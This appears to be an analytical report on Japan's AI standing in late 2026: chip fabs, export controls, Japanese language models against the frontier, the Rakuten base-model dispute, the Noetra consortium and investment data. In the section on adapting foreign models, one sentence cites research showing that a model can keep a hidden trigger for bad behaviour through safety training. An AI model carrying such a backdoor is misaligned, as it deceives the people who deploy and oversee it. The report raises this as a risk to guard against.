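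Releasing easier products first is normal, and TSMC does it too. The change also hurts Japan's plans for robots and vehicles less than its prospects of making data-centre accelerators. But customers' new requirements do not explain the trouble with SRAM, which the general version also needs. Rapidus might still produce some chips by March 2028, but it looks unlikely to produce them in volume and at a competitive yield by then, given that it reportedly lacked a working memory cell in November 2026.

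TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometre chips in late 2025 and by the summer of 2026 was making them steadily for Apple, according to the same Nikkei article. Rapidus' data-centre chips will therefore come at least two years after TSMC's. Rapidus' chief technology officer, Kazunari Ishimaru, hopes to cut the gap to about six months at the 1-nanometre generation, according to TrendForce, a market-research firm. That also looks optimistic, because Rapidus plans to make 1.4-nanometre chips from around 2029, while Taiwanese press reports suggest TSMC could be mass-producing 1-nanometre chips in the second half of 2028.

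#### Customers and money

Even a working factory would need a lot of orders. Rapidus plans to start with about 6,000 wafers a month and reach 25,000 within a year. The buildings and machines cost the same however many chips they produce, so each chip costs more to make when the factory runs below capacity. Koike said in February 2026 that Rapidus was in talks with more than 60 companies and had given about ten of them preliminary prices. As of July, none had signed a contract for volume production, according to Tom's Hardware.

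The best-known prospective customers are two American companies, IBM and the chip designer Tenstorrent. Koike named both in TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Flags U.S. Firms as Potential Customers* (2025). Tenstorrent has worked with Rapidus since 2023 on an accelerator for use outside data centres, but in July 2026 Qualcomm was considering buying Tenstorrent, and a new owner could take its orders elsewhere. Fujitsu has considered using Rapidus for a later processor, which would need the 1.4-nanometre process. These are reasonable first customers, but a factory of this size probably needs at least one much larger buyer.

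So far, the government has funded Rapidus in place of customers. Rapidus (2026) announced a funding round of 267.6 billion yen, of which the state provided 100 billion. A further state investment raised the company's capital to 424.95 billion yen by June. Government grants and contracts are much larger. By November the government had formally allocated more than 2 trillion yen, and its planned support comes to about 2.9 trillion. Tom's Hardware reports that Rapidus needs roughly 5 trillion yen to reach stable 2-nanometre production and more than 7 trillion over the life of the project. Private investors or additional public funding must therefore still provide about 2 trillion of the first 5 trillion.

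The government holds about 11.5 percent of the votes in Rapidus, a share that would rise to roughly 60 percent if the company performed badly, and it can veto major decisions such as technology partnerships. These powers let it keep Rapidus in Japanese hands, but they do not ensure that the company's manufacturing process will work. Economy minister Ryosei Akazawa said in October that the government was prepared to support Rapidus until it could finance itself.

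Rapidus might eventually succeed after several years of delay, according to the same account that described the SRAM problem. Japan wants an alternative to Taiwan, so a late factory could still be worth having even if its chips were no longer the most advanced. But Japan would have to pay for the years of delay, and the factory would do little for its AI ranking before 2030.

### TSMC in Kumamoto

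TSMC's plants in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu, may be a less risky source of advanced chips for Japan. The first plant, in which Sony, Denso and Toyota are minority investors, began mass production in December 2024. It makes older types of chip for cars, industrial machines and cameras. In October 2026 the economy ministry approved a smaller plan for this plant. The new plan cuts planned output from 55,000 wafers a month to 45,000 and drops the 12- and 16-nanometre chips, which would have been the plant's most advanced.

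TSMC first intended the second plant for 6- to 12-nanometre chips but now plans to make 3-nanometre chips there, because it expects demand from AI to grow. Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026) reports that production is due to start in December 2028, with a first stage of 6,000 wafers a month, compared with 48,000 in the older plan. TSMC would expand production later if the Japanese government provided more money. The original subsidy was to be 732 billion yen.

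Six thousand wafers a month is small for TSMC but not for Japan. At 60 large chips to a wafer, that is 4.3 million chips a year. If half of them worked and each accelerator used two, as Nvidia's Blackwell does, the plant could supply the processors for about a million accelerators a year. By comparison, Japan's three best-documented AI machines together have the computing capacity of about 22,000 H100s.

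Japan would not automatically get these chips, though. TSMC makes what its customers order, and Nvidia could order them and send them to Texas. Accelerators would still need memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Packaging might become less of an obstacle, because TSMC is also expanding advanced packaging and chip design in Japan, according to *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push* (Wang, 2026).

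Kumamoto will not have TSMC's newest technology either. TSMC already makes 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan, and it should open another 3-nanometre plant there in the first half of 2028, several months before Kumamoto's, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). The Japanese plant would be more useful as insurance against a war or blockade around Taiwan, though Kumamoto has its own hazards. An earthquake in 2026 disrupted production at the first plant there, which had returned to normal by early August, according to Chiang's *Kumamoto semiconductor production recovers, TSMC's Japan subsidiary returns to normal operations* (2026).

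Kyushu's chip output has risen by 60 percent during TSMC's expansion, but local companies have won only a limited share of the growing spending, according to Wang (2026) in *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion*. The Kumamoto plants are good for Japan's security of supply, but TSMC keeps the technology and chooses the customers.

### Japanese AI chip designs

A few Japanese companies design AI processors. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, has developed the MN-Core series since the 2010s and uses the chips in its own computers. They omit much of an ordinary processor's control circuitry and rely on software to schedule work in advance, which saves power but makes them harder to program. In January 2025, the company agreed to work with Rapidus and Sakura Internet on domestic AI infrastructure. Fujitsu is developing Monaka, an energy-efficient general-purpose processor that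 can run AI models but cannot replace Nvidia accelerators for training large ones.

The planned successor to the Fugaku supercomputer is a fair indication of Japan's position. RIKEN, the state research institute leading the project, announced in August 2025 that Fujitsu would design the general-purpose processors and Nvidia the accelerators. The original Fugaku used only Fujitsu processors. Nvidia's participation will probably give researchers a better machine, partly because most AI software already runs on its chips. This would also be an obstacle for any Japanese accelerator.

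SoftBank has a stronger position in chip design through its stake of about 90 percent in Arm, a British company whose processor designs are in nearly every smartphone and a growing number of servers. It has also bought Graphcore, a British maker of AI chips, and Ampere, an American designer of server processors. SoftBank profits if these companies succeed, but their engineers are mostly abroad, and foreign governments could restrict the companies' exports to Japan.

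### Can Japan use its position as a supplier?

The government thinks Japan's strength as a supplier can help make up for these gaps. The Cabinet Office's Second AI Basic Plan aims to make Japan "more indispensable than ever" in chips, equipment and materials. A large market share can be misleading, because a supplier has bargaining power only if its customers cannot replace it quickly and believe it might stop selling.

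Chipmakers are slow to change materials because a small impurity can ruin thousands of wafers. TSMC lost about $550 million in quarterly revenue in early 2019 after using a defective batch of photoresist. Testing a new supplier often takes a year or more, and photoresist keeps for only months, so a factory cannot store enough to last through a long dispute. An embargo on machines would take effect more slowly, because a factory could keep running the coating machines it already has until it needed spare parts, although it could not expand.

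Japan tried something close to this in July 2019. During a dispute with South Korea over wartime labour, it required individual licences to export photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide, a material for displays. It cited security controls as the reason. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running. South Korean companies increased production of hydrogen fluoride, which is used to clean and etch wafers, and imports of it from Japan fell by more than 80 percent between 2018 and 2020. Japanese producers did not fully recover the lost sales.

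Photoresist was much harder to replace. Samsung reportedly turned to a Belgian plant partly owned by JSR, a Japanese company. Several years later, South Korea still bought most of its advanced resist from Japanese companies, although DuPont and a Korean producer, Dongjin Semichem, had begun to compete. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023 after relations improved. South Korea had not conceded in 2019, and the restrictions had given its chipmakers a reason to buy elsewhere.

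Controls on chipmaking machines have had more effect, but Japan imposed them along with the United States and the Netherlands. The United States restricted exports to China in October 2022. Japan followed in July 2023 with licence requirements for 23 types of equipment, and the Netherlands restricted exports of more ASML scanners that September. Each country's controls would have been weaker without the others, because a Chinese factory that loses access to a Japanese machine may be able to buy an American one, or the reverse.

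SMIC still makes AI chips, though these controls have kept it from using the most efficient way of making advanced chips. The controls have also given Chinese equipment makers such as Naura and AMEC a protected market. Chinese companies bought large quantities of foreign machines before the rules tightened, and many that the rules did not cover. China provided around 40 percent of sales at Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest equipment maker, in the year to March 2025. A complete embargo would therefore be very expensive for the company, which makes the threat of one less credible.

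China can also retaliate. It produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips, and has required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023. In 2026 it added restrictions on dual-use goods for Japan. Replacing Chinese supplies is also slow. After China held back rare earths from Japan in 2010, Japan invested in Australian mines, recycling and products that need less of these metals. It took about a decade to reduce China's share of Japan's rare earth supply from around 90 percent to around 60 percent. Japan could hurt Chinese chip factories by withholding supplies, much as China could hurt Japanese magnet makers, and this probably makes both governments more cautious.

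Japan seems much less likely to use this power against the United States, whose chips and AI services it needs most. If Japan stopped selling photoresist to TSMC to put pressure on Washington, TSMC would make fewer Nvidia processors, and SoftBank would be among the customers waiting for them. Japan would also harm its main military ally. Its chip suppliers are more useful for persuading others to include Japan than for threatening to cut off their supplies.

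There is limited evidence that this works. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could import, but exempted 18 partners, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, which are all essential to chip production. New Zealand and Norway were also exempt, however, so good relations with Washington were evidently enough. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before the main limits took effect.

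## AI models: Japanese systems against the American and Chinese frontier

Japanese developers have little compute, so they either train fairly small models or start from models that American and Chinese companies have trained. Neither approach had produced a frontier model by early December 2026.

### The frontier

The most capable public models in November 2026 were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, all American. Fable 5.2 led on December 3 with 368 points on the Progress Index v1, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports this figure and converts differences in score into time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the best Chinese open-weight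 model was about three months behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was about six months behind.

Epoch AI gets a similar result with a different index. It estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Both estimates cover only public models, and companies may have had better unreleased ones.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in performance. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) brought harder tests into its other main measure, the Intelligence Index, and the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. These scores predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra:

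| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v5, overall | 58 | 57 | 46 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 68% | 64% | 37% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 59% | 63% | 34% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 61% | 72% | 45% |

Kimi beat every American model on one of the nine tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it scored 67 percent. The next-best Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, were much weaker. Both scored 32 overall, below Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model that scored 36.

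Google's models do best when ordinary users judge them. On Arena, a website where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, Gemini 4 Carbon came first in the week to November 15, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界.

China also has many developers near the top. The twelve highest-scoring entries in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* come from nine Chinese developers. Japan has at least one open-weight model large enough for that list, from the online retailer Rakuten, but it is not among the twelve.

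### Training from scratch

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random parameters and adjusts them on a very large body of text. LLM-jp-4, which the National Institute of Informatics (NII) released in April 2026, is a well-documented Japanese example. NII assembled 19.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and trained the models on about 11.7 trillion of them, according to a project summary published by ABCI, the national AI computing service. A model at this stage can continue a text but is poor at following requests. NII therefore trained the models further, first on answers to about 1.3 million instructions and then on about 150,000 examples of which answers people or other models prefer.

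The compute for the main training run is roughly six operations per parameter per token. For the smaller LLM-jp-4 model, which has 8.6 billion parameters:

6 × (8.6 × 10^9) × (11.7 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^23 operations

ABCI 3.0 could do that in about three days if its processors reached 40 percent of their peak rate. Renting the same capacity would cost about $1 million at $2.50 an hour for each H100.

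Larger models are still affordable by this measure. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), another state body, has trained a 208-billion-parameter model on 12 terabytes of Japanese text, according to a second summary from ABCI. Twelve terabytes is perhaps 2.5 trillion tokens, so the training would have cost around $5 million. DeepSeek reported a similar figure, $5.6 million, for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024. By the same method, Grok 3 would have cost several hundred million dollars.

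These sums exclude salaries, data and the experiments before the final run, which can easily cost more than the run itself. But they suggest that compute alone did not stop Japan from making a model like DeepSeek V3. A Japanese company with $6 million would also have needed DeepSeek's engineers and the results of their earlier experiments.

Even a Japanese model trained from scratch has some foreign elements. LLM-jp-4 ran on Nvidia chips, and NII acknowledges that its smaller version follows the design of Meta's Llama 2. Borrowing a published design is fairly harmless, since nobody can withdraw it. Synthetic text, which AI models write for training other models, is a less obvious foreign element. Japanese developers use it because there is much less text in Japanese than in English. If a foreign model wrote the text, the new model may learn some of the foreign model's errors.

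### Adapting and combining foreign models

Continued training is much cheaper than training a model from scratch. The developer downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on Japanese text, then on instructions and reasoning problems. Adding 200 billion tokens to a model with 33 billion parameters would cost about $70,000 in rented compute. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, so a Japanese company that added 200 billion would supply less than 1 percent of the total.

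Most of the resulting model's knowledge and ability therefore comes from abroad. The Japanese company depends on the original developer for the next version and has to trust parameters it cannot fully inspect. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model can keep a hidden trigger for bad behaviour through later safety training.

A developer can also combine existing models without much new training. Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, became known in 2024 for merging the parameters of related models, using an automated search to find the best mixtures. Its more recent service, Sakana Fugu, keeps the models separate and has them collaborate on a task, according to Kishima (2026), in *Japan's 'Sakana Fugu' multiagent AI scores well against Fable 5, GPT 5.5*. Building the coordinating software costs much less than training a large model, but every answer requires running several models, and Sakana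 has to pay for each use of any that belong to other companies.

Such a service can perform close to the frontier because it can pass much of its work to frontier models. The operator can also switch suppliers if one company withdraws access, but this would help little if the United States restricted all of them at once.

### The main Japanese developers

| Developer | Model and release | Parameters | Origin | Licence |
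|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred Networks | PLaMo 3.0 Prime, June 2026 | 31 billion in the largest public base model | From scratch | Commercial service; conditions on the base model |
| NII | LLM-jp-4, April 2026 | 8.6 billion; 32 billion | From scratch | Apache 2.0 |
| NTT | tsuzumi 2, October 2025 | 30 billion | From scratch | Commercial |
| SoftBank | Sarashina2.2, March 2025 | Up to 3.4 billion; 70 billion in the previous version | From scratch | Open-weight |
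| NEC | cotomi v3, March 2026 | About 13 billion | Own design | Commercial |
| Rakuten | Rakuten AI 3.0, March 2026 | 671 billion | Almost certainly DeepSeek V3 (China) | Apache 2.0 |
| ELYZA | ELYZA-Thinking-1.0, May 2025 | 33 billion | Alibaba's Qwen (China) | Open-weight |
| Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST | GPT-OSS Swallow, February 2026 | 20 billion; 120 billion | OpenAI's gpt-oss (US) | Apache 2.0 |
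| Shisa.AI | Shisa V2 405B, 2025 | 405 billion | Meta's Llama 3.1 (US) | Llama licence |
| Sakana AI | Sakana Fugu, June 2026 | Several models | Combines existing models | Commercial service |

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and modify a model, including for profit. SoftBank and ELYZA may use newer models in their commercial services than the public ones in the table.

Preferred Networks has probably gone furthest with training from scratch. It first built a model with 100 billion parameters, then concentrated on smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Its *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes removing less useful parts of a larger model and retraining what was left. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model performed about as well as the earlier 100-billion-parameter one.

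The company then worked with NICT, which has collected Japanese text from tens of billions of web pages. Together they trained models with 2, 8 and 31 billion parameters, and Preferred Networks developed PLaMo 3.0 Prime from these. According to Morishige's *I tried PLaMo 3.0 Prime* (2026), the company officially released that model on June 22, 2026, with an option to reason before answering. Anyone can download the 31-billion-parameter base model, but Preferred Networks tells commercial users to contact it first in *PLaMo 3 NICT 2604 31B Base*.

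NII is more open. It has published the training text and methods for LLM-jp-4 as well as the parameters, so other researchers can repeat and check the work. NII's *A Fully Open Large Language Model with Approximately 172 Billion Parameters* reports that the institute's earlier model, from December 2024, had 172 billion parameters but was trained on only 2.1 trillion tokens. The LLM-jp-4 models are far smaller, but NII trained them on more than five times as much text. It planned to release larger versions by March 2027.

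Many of the better-known adapted models are built on Alibaba's Qwen. ELYZA, a subsidiary of the telecommunications company KDDI, has used Qwen or its reasoning version, QwQ, as have the AI company ABEJA and the start-up rinna. In January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek published a Qwen model it had retrained, the internet company CyberAgent released a Japanese version. Japanese developers also build on American models. Swallow Project's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) presents models that the Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST built on OpenAI's, and describes them as the best open models of their size at the time.

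### The dispute over Rakuten AI 3.0

These developers usually disclose the foreign base, often in the model's name, but Rakuten did not. On March 17, 2026, it announced "Japan's largest high-performance AI model", with about 700 billion parameters. It attributed the model to its own data and research and "the best from the open source community", without naming a base model (Rakuten, 2026).

The same day, developers found the name "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file that software reads to load Rakuten's model. The number of layers and their width also matched DeepSeek V3, according to the Taiwanese technology blog KOCPC and the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive. Neither outlet is especially authoritative, but their account is easy to check against Rakuten's own figures of 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active for each token, which are the same as DeepSeek V3's.

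Rakuten almost certainly started with DeepSeek's trained parameters, though the match does not quite prove it. A developer can borrow an architecture and train it from scratch, as Moonshot did with an earlier Kimi model, but Moonshot changed some of the dimensions. Rakuten apparently changed none, and its wording suggests that it adapted an existing model.

That was legal in principle, because DeepSeek's MIT licence lets anyone modify and sell the model if copies keep the licence text. KOCPC reports that Rakuten had removed this text and only later added a notice file. Rakuten's main failing was therefore poor disclosure, which matters to customers who chose the model to avoid depending on Chinese AI and to taxpayers, who paid part of the training cost. One developer's survey, CodeNote's *Local LLM Development by Japanese Companies*, lists the model as based on Mistral, a French family, perhaps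 because Rakuten had used Mistral for its earlier models.

### The GENIAC programme

The public money came from the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC), which the economy ministry and the state development agency NEDO run. It began in February 2024 and supports developers in phases (RCR Wireless, *Rakuten gets involved in Japanese gen AI initiative*). GENIAC subsidises compute for training foundation models, helps developers obtain data and brings them together to share what they learn. The third phase, for which the organisers chose Rakuten in July 2025, put more emphasis on practical use, and a separate contest offered 800 million yen in prizes for applications.

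Preferred Networks is the best example of what the programme can do. It trained its 100-billion-parameter model in the first phase, and in the second it aimed to match that performance at less than a tenth of the running cost, according to GENIAC's *Challengers Taking on Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2025). Supporting many teams has given Japan more people who know how to train a model, but it has also divided limited compute among those teams, which is a poor way to produce one very strong model.

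GENIAC could fairly easily avoid another Rakuten affair by requiring every recipient to publish the name of its base model, that model's licence and the amount of further training. Banning foreign base models would go too far, because adapting a good one is often the best use of a small grant.

### How far behind are the Japanese models?

No independent tester seems to have run the best Japanese models and the frontier models of November 2026 on the same test. The lag can still be estimated from the older foreign models that Japanese ones have matched.

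| Japanese model | Test | Foreign model for comparison | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 32B, April 2026 | Japanese MT-Bench | Above GPT-4o (May 2024), 7.82 to 7.29 | 23 |
| LLM-jp-4, April 2026 | llm-jp-eval v2.1.3 | About level with gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | 8 |
| Rakuten AI 3.0, March 2026 | Several Japanese tests | Above GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22 |
| PLaMo 2.2 Prime, January 2026 | JFBench | About level with GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 2 |

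All these results come from developers or people close to them, and they vary widely by test, from 2 months to 23. Preferred Networks created JFBench, which measures how well a model follows instructions in Japanese. The company has acknowledged the limits of such comparisons before. When an earlier PLaMo model did better than GPT-5 at calling external software tools, Preferred Networks noted that the test penalises GPT-5's tendency to answer from its own knowledge or ask the user questions.

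MT-Bench is broader, with conversations about subjects from mathematics to role play, but it is rather easy for current models. Another AI model grades the answers, which for LLM-jp-4 was GPT-5.4, according to LLM-jp's *llm jp 4 8b instruct*.

The comparison with gpt-oss-20b is the most useful for judging general ability, because OpenAI placed that model at about the level of its own o3-mini, from January 2025. If LLM-jp-4 roughly matches that level too, it was 14 months behind a good American model when NII released it, and 22 months behind by December 2026. The true lag is longer because o3-mini was not quite the best model of its time, and LLM-jp-4 would probably show more weaknesses on the harder tests of late 2026. But PLaMo 3.0 Prime is newer and may well be better than LLM-jp-4.

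The best models trained from scratch in Japan are therefore an estimated two years behind the American frontier in general ability, though the true figure could be as low as 18 months or as high as 30. The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind that frontier, so Japan trails China by nearly as much as it trails the United States.

Adapted models can be much closer to the frontier, because they trail it mostly by the base model's lag plus the time spent adapting it. GPT-OSS Swallow came out six months after OpenAI released the original. A Japanese team that took Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 and spent three months adapting it could have a model about half a year behind the frontier. That model would be far better than any Japanese model trained from scratch, but it would be built on a Chinese base.

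### Is there still a Japanese-language advantage?

Early American models were noticeably weaker in Japanese than in English, and they split Japanese text into more tokens, which made it more expensive to process. This gave Japanese developers an obvious market, but their advantage has mostly disappeared for large models. The top five models in Artificial Analysis' *Japanese Language* all come from Google and Anthropic, with scores of 93 or 94. These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones have little room to improve on those scores.

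One of the tests behind that ranking, Global-MMLU-Lite, consists of exam questions in many languages. A model can do well on it without knowing much about Japanese local government or which level of politeness suits a complaint to a supplier. The Swallow Project, whose researchers at the Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST test other developers' models as well as their own, therefore includes JamC-QA, which tests knowledge specific to Japan. Training on domestic text is more likely to help with these questions than with mathematics. Benchmarks can also quickly become too easy. In May 2026 the project dropped MATH-100, a Japanese mathematics test that Rakuten had used to promote its model in March, because scores had come too close to the maximum.

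Small models are a better opportunity for Japanese developers. A hospital or bank could run either the 8.6-billion-parameter LLM-jp-4 or Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on its own machines, and LLM-jp-4 scored higher on Japanese MT-Bench, at 7.54 against 7.14. Some of this lead is due to age, since the Qwen model was nearly a year older and Alibaba had already released its successor.

NII used GPT-5.4 to grade Japanese answers, and the Swallow Project used GPT-5.2. Both Japanese groups evidently consider American models good enough at Japanese to grade other models' answers.

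### Noetra

The government and much of Japanese industry are backing a single national project. Noetra, a company whose core members are Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda, announced on July 16, 2026 that it had begun full-scale development of a multimodal foundation model, which handles images, sound and video as well as text. NEDO had selected the proposal on June 30, according to the technology analysts theCUBE Research, and the state is to provide up to 1 trillion yen over five years.

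Noetra's 44 investors include several developers that already train or adapt their own models, among them Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Sakana AI and Fujitsu. Robot makers such as Fanuc and Yaskawa have also invested, as have steelmakers, banks and insurers. NTT and Toyota are notably absent from the 42 major participants that Noetra names. Many of the engineers are on loan from AIST, Preferred Networks and the member companies. Thirteen universities and research institutes, including Oxford and Cambridge, are to work on subjects such as image generation and cooperation between people and robots, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026).

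| Date | Target |
|---|---|
| By March 2027 | First reasoning model, for Japanese text and AI agents |
| April 2027 | Start of construction of Noetra's own computing site |
| June 2028 | Site in operation with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs |
| Fiscal 2028 | Model that handles text, images, video and audio together |
| Fiscal 2030 | "Real-world Native AI", which understands space and physical properties |

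Noetra is starting on rented Japanese compute. Its own site, in Sakai, would have 27,500 Rubin processors. Each performs roughly eight or nine times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so by that measure the site would equal about 230,000 H100s, some 17 times SoftBank's present cluster. With that, Noetra could train a model like Grok 3 within about two months.

But the site would open more than three years after Grok 3. 快科技's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026) reports that Nikkei expected it to be among the largest in the world. That looks very unlikely for 2028, because Colossus 2 already had about five times the site's planned computing capacity in November 2026. At the recent rate of growth, the record for a single site would rise more than sixfold by June 2028.

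Noetra does not seem to have released a model by early December 2026, and there was little public sign of progress after the July launch. The first model is not due until March 2027, so this is not alarming, but the consortium's ability to train a competitive model was still untested when the government drafted the third-place goal.

### Should Japan build a large general model?

Hironobu Tamba left SoftBank to become president of Noetra, which he calls a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*). He wants to offer the world an alternative to American and Chinese AI, and argues in Asia Times that domestic control matters more as AI becomes central to a business. theCUBE Research adds a security argument, that factories dependent on American AI could lose access to it.

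SoftBank's chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa, instead stresses the need for Japanese companies to be able to use their industrial data securely inside the country. This is a good argument for domestic data centres but a weak one for training models from scratch, because a manufacturer can keep its data in Japan by running a downloaded Qwen or gpt-oss model on its own servers.

A better reason to train base models in Japan is that foreign companies may stop publishing their parameters. Moonshot and Amazon release open-weight models because it suits them, and Japan has no influence over whether they continue. If they stopped, Japanese developers would have to improve an ageing model themselves, which would require people who had trained large models before. Japan will only have such people in 2030 if they can practise now. A Japanese base model would also be easier to trust in defence work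 than a Chinese one.

However, Japan would be spending heavily on a general model when others give theirs away. A model two years behind the frontier would have few willing customers, and the American and Chinese companies would keep improving theirs. Nikkei gives this as the reason Noetra is concentrating on manufacturing. Japan finds it increasingly difficult to catch up in areas such as cyber defence, where the most advanced models matter most, but Noetra's members have decades of factory records, which the leading laboratories mostly lack.

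Independence would be incomplete in any case. In *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026), the market-research firm IDC describes the project under the heading "A Sovereignty Built on Dependence" and regards execution as the real test. The United States could not easily stop Noetra from using chips it had already installed, but it could block sales of the next generation.

Large consortia also have a mixed record in Japan. The trade ministry's chip project of 1976 to 1980 helped Japanese companies take the lead in memory chips. Its Fifth Generation Computer project, which began in 1982, produced computers for logical reasoning that industry hardly used, because cheaper general-purpose machines had improved faster. Noetra's model could also go largely unused if it is still in development when a free Chinese or American one can control robots well.

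A moderately large general model still seems worth building, both as a base for industrial models and to train engineers. With the compute Noetra expects to have, trying to match the frontier in general ability would be a mistake. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that funding after the first year depends on progress, which gives the government a good opportunity to change course. It could require Noetra to test each model against the best foreign open-weight model of the same size, after giving both the same Japanese factory data. If the foreign model performed much better, Noetra would do better to adapt it and use the compute for robots.

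## Money: public programmes and private investment

The trillion yen of state money for Noetra is small beside other sums in news about Japanese AI, which go up to 370 trillion yen. These sums measure different things, and several include others.

### Kinds of money

Suppose the Japanese robot maker from the earlier examples receives "1 billion yen of support" from the government. The company would keep a grant but have to repay a loan. The government might instead guarantee a bank's loan and pay only if the company defaults. With a 5 percent risk of default and nothing recovered, that guarantee would cost taxpayers 50 million yen on average. The government could also buy shares, and might make a profit on them.

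Private money varies just as much. Venture investors buy shares in young companies that cannot yet pay for their own growth. Large companies mostly build data centres with profits or borrowed money, and venture statistics exclude this capital spending. The biggest headline figures usually add up what governments and companies expect to spend over many years, often before anyone has committed the money.

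The same yen can also be counted several times. If Noetra uses a grant to rent processors that SoftBank has bought, the money may appear as public support, as Noetra's research spending and as SoftBank's capital spending.

### Private investment in 2025

Stanford HAI is the usual source for comparing countries, and it takes its investment data from the research firm Quid. "Private investment" here means venture capital, private equity and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

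| | United States | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Private AI investment, 2013–25 | $757.3 billion | $131.8 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | 56 |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2013–25 | 8,909 | 1,766 | 444 |
| Investment per company, 2013–25 | $85 million | $75 million | $16 million |

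American AI companies raised about 258 times as much as Japanese ones in 2025, and Chinese companies raised 11 times as much. Japan ranked fourteenth in the world that year and twelfth for the whole period. The amount raised per person was about $9 in both Japan and China, and about $840 in the United States.

The last row, which divides the totals by the number of companies, suggests that Japan lags more in the size of its AI companies than in their number. Since 2013 the United States has had 20 times as many newly funded AI companies as Japan, but they have raised 108 times as much. A few giants such as OpenAI account for some of the gap. Another reason is that Japanese start-ups often list on the Tokyo stock exchange while they are still small, instead of raising large private rounds. Sakana AI's round of 20 billion yen (about $135 million) in November 2025 made up 12 percent of Japan's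 total for the year.

The government wants Japan to have 100,000 start-ups, up from 25,000 in 2025, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Outline of the Japan's Growth Strategy* (2026). More start-ups would do little for AI if each remained small. The strategy also proposes to develop lead investors who can support a company from its first funding to its sale or listing, which seems to address that problem more directly.

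In the Second AI Basic Plan, Japan's Cabinet Office acknowledges that the gap in private investment between Japan and "other growing countries" had widened by 2025, and that investment is rising sharply even in countries with smaller economies than Japan's. Stanford HAI's data show that Japan fell further behind the United States and China in 2025 even though its own investment grew. Private AI investment rose by 160 percent in the United States and by 32 percent in China. In Japan it rose by roughly a fifth, from the previous year's index figure of about $0.9 billion for 2024.

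### What these figures omit

The Chinese figure is less than China's total spending on AI, partly because it leaves out government guidance funds. The Chinese state sets up these investment funds both to earn a return and to promote its industrial priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that they put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, out of $912 billion across all industries. The $184 billion is more than all the private AI investment in China from 2013 to 2025.

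The other large omission is what established companies invest in their own businesses without venture funding. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly planned capital spending of 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) for 2026, nearly twice China's total private AI investment in 2025. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

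Counting capital spending, however, raises the American figure much more. At the start of 2026, Amazon forecast spending of about $200 billion for the year, Google's parent Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Microsoft had spent $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of $150 billion a year. Together the four were on course to spend about $650 billion in 2026, more than twice what investors put into all American AI companies in 2025. Some of that goes on warehouses and ordinary servers, but most of it is for AI.

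Adding the $650 billion to the $286 billion would count some money twice. OpenAI raises money from investors and uses much of it to rent computing power from companies such as Microsoft, which need the rent to pay for their data centres.

Japan's figure has the same gaps, since it excludes what Toyota spends on self-driving research and what SoftBank spends on processors. But Japan has no company that invests in AI infrastructure on the scale of ByteDance, let alone Amazon. NTT, one of Japan's largest data-centre operators, planned in 2023 to invest at least 1.5 trillion yen in data centres over five years. That minimum is under $2 billion a year, and many of the sites are abroad.

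### The 370 trillion yen plan

The Japanese government expects public and private investment in 17 strategic fields to total more than 370 trillion yen over the fifteen years to fiscal 2040, or about 25 trillion yen a year. The Cabinet Secretariat has a separate target of 250 trillion yen for domestic private capital investment across the whole economy in fiscal 2040 alone.

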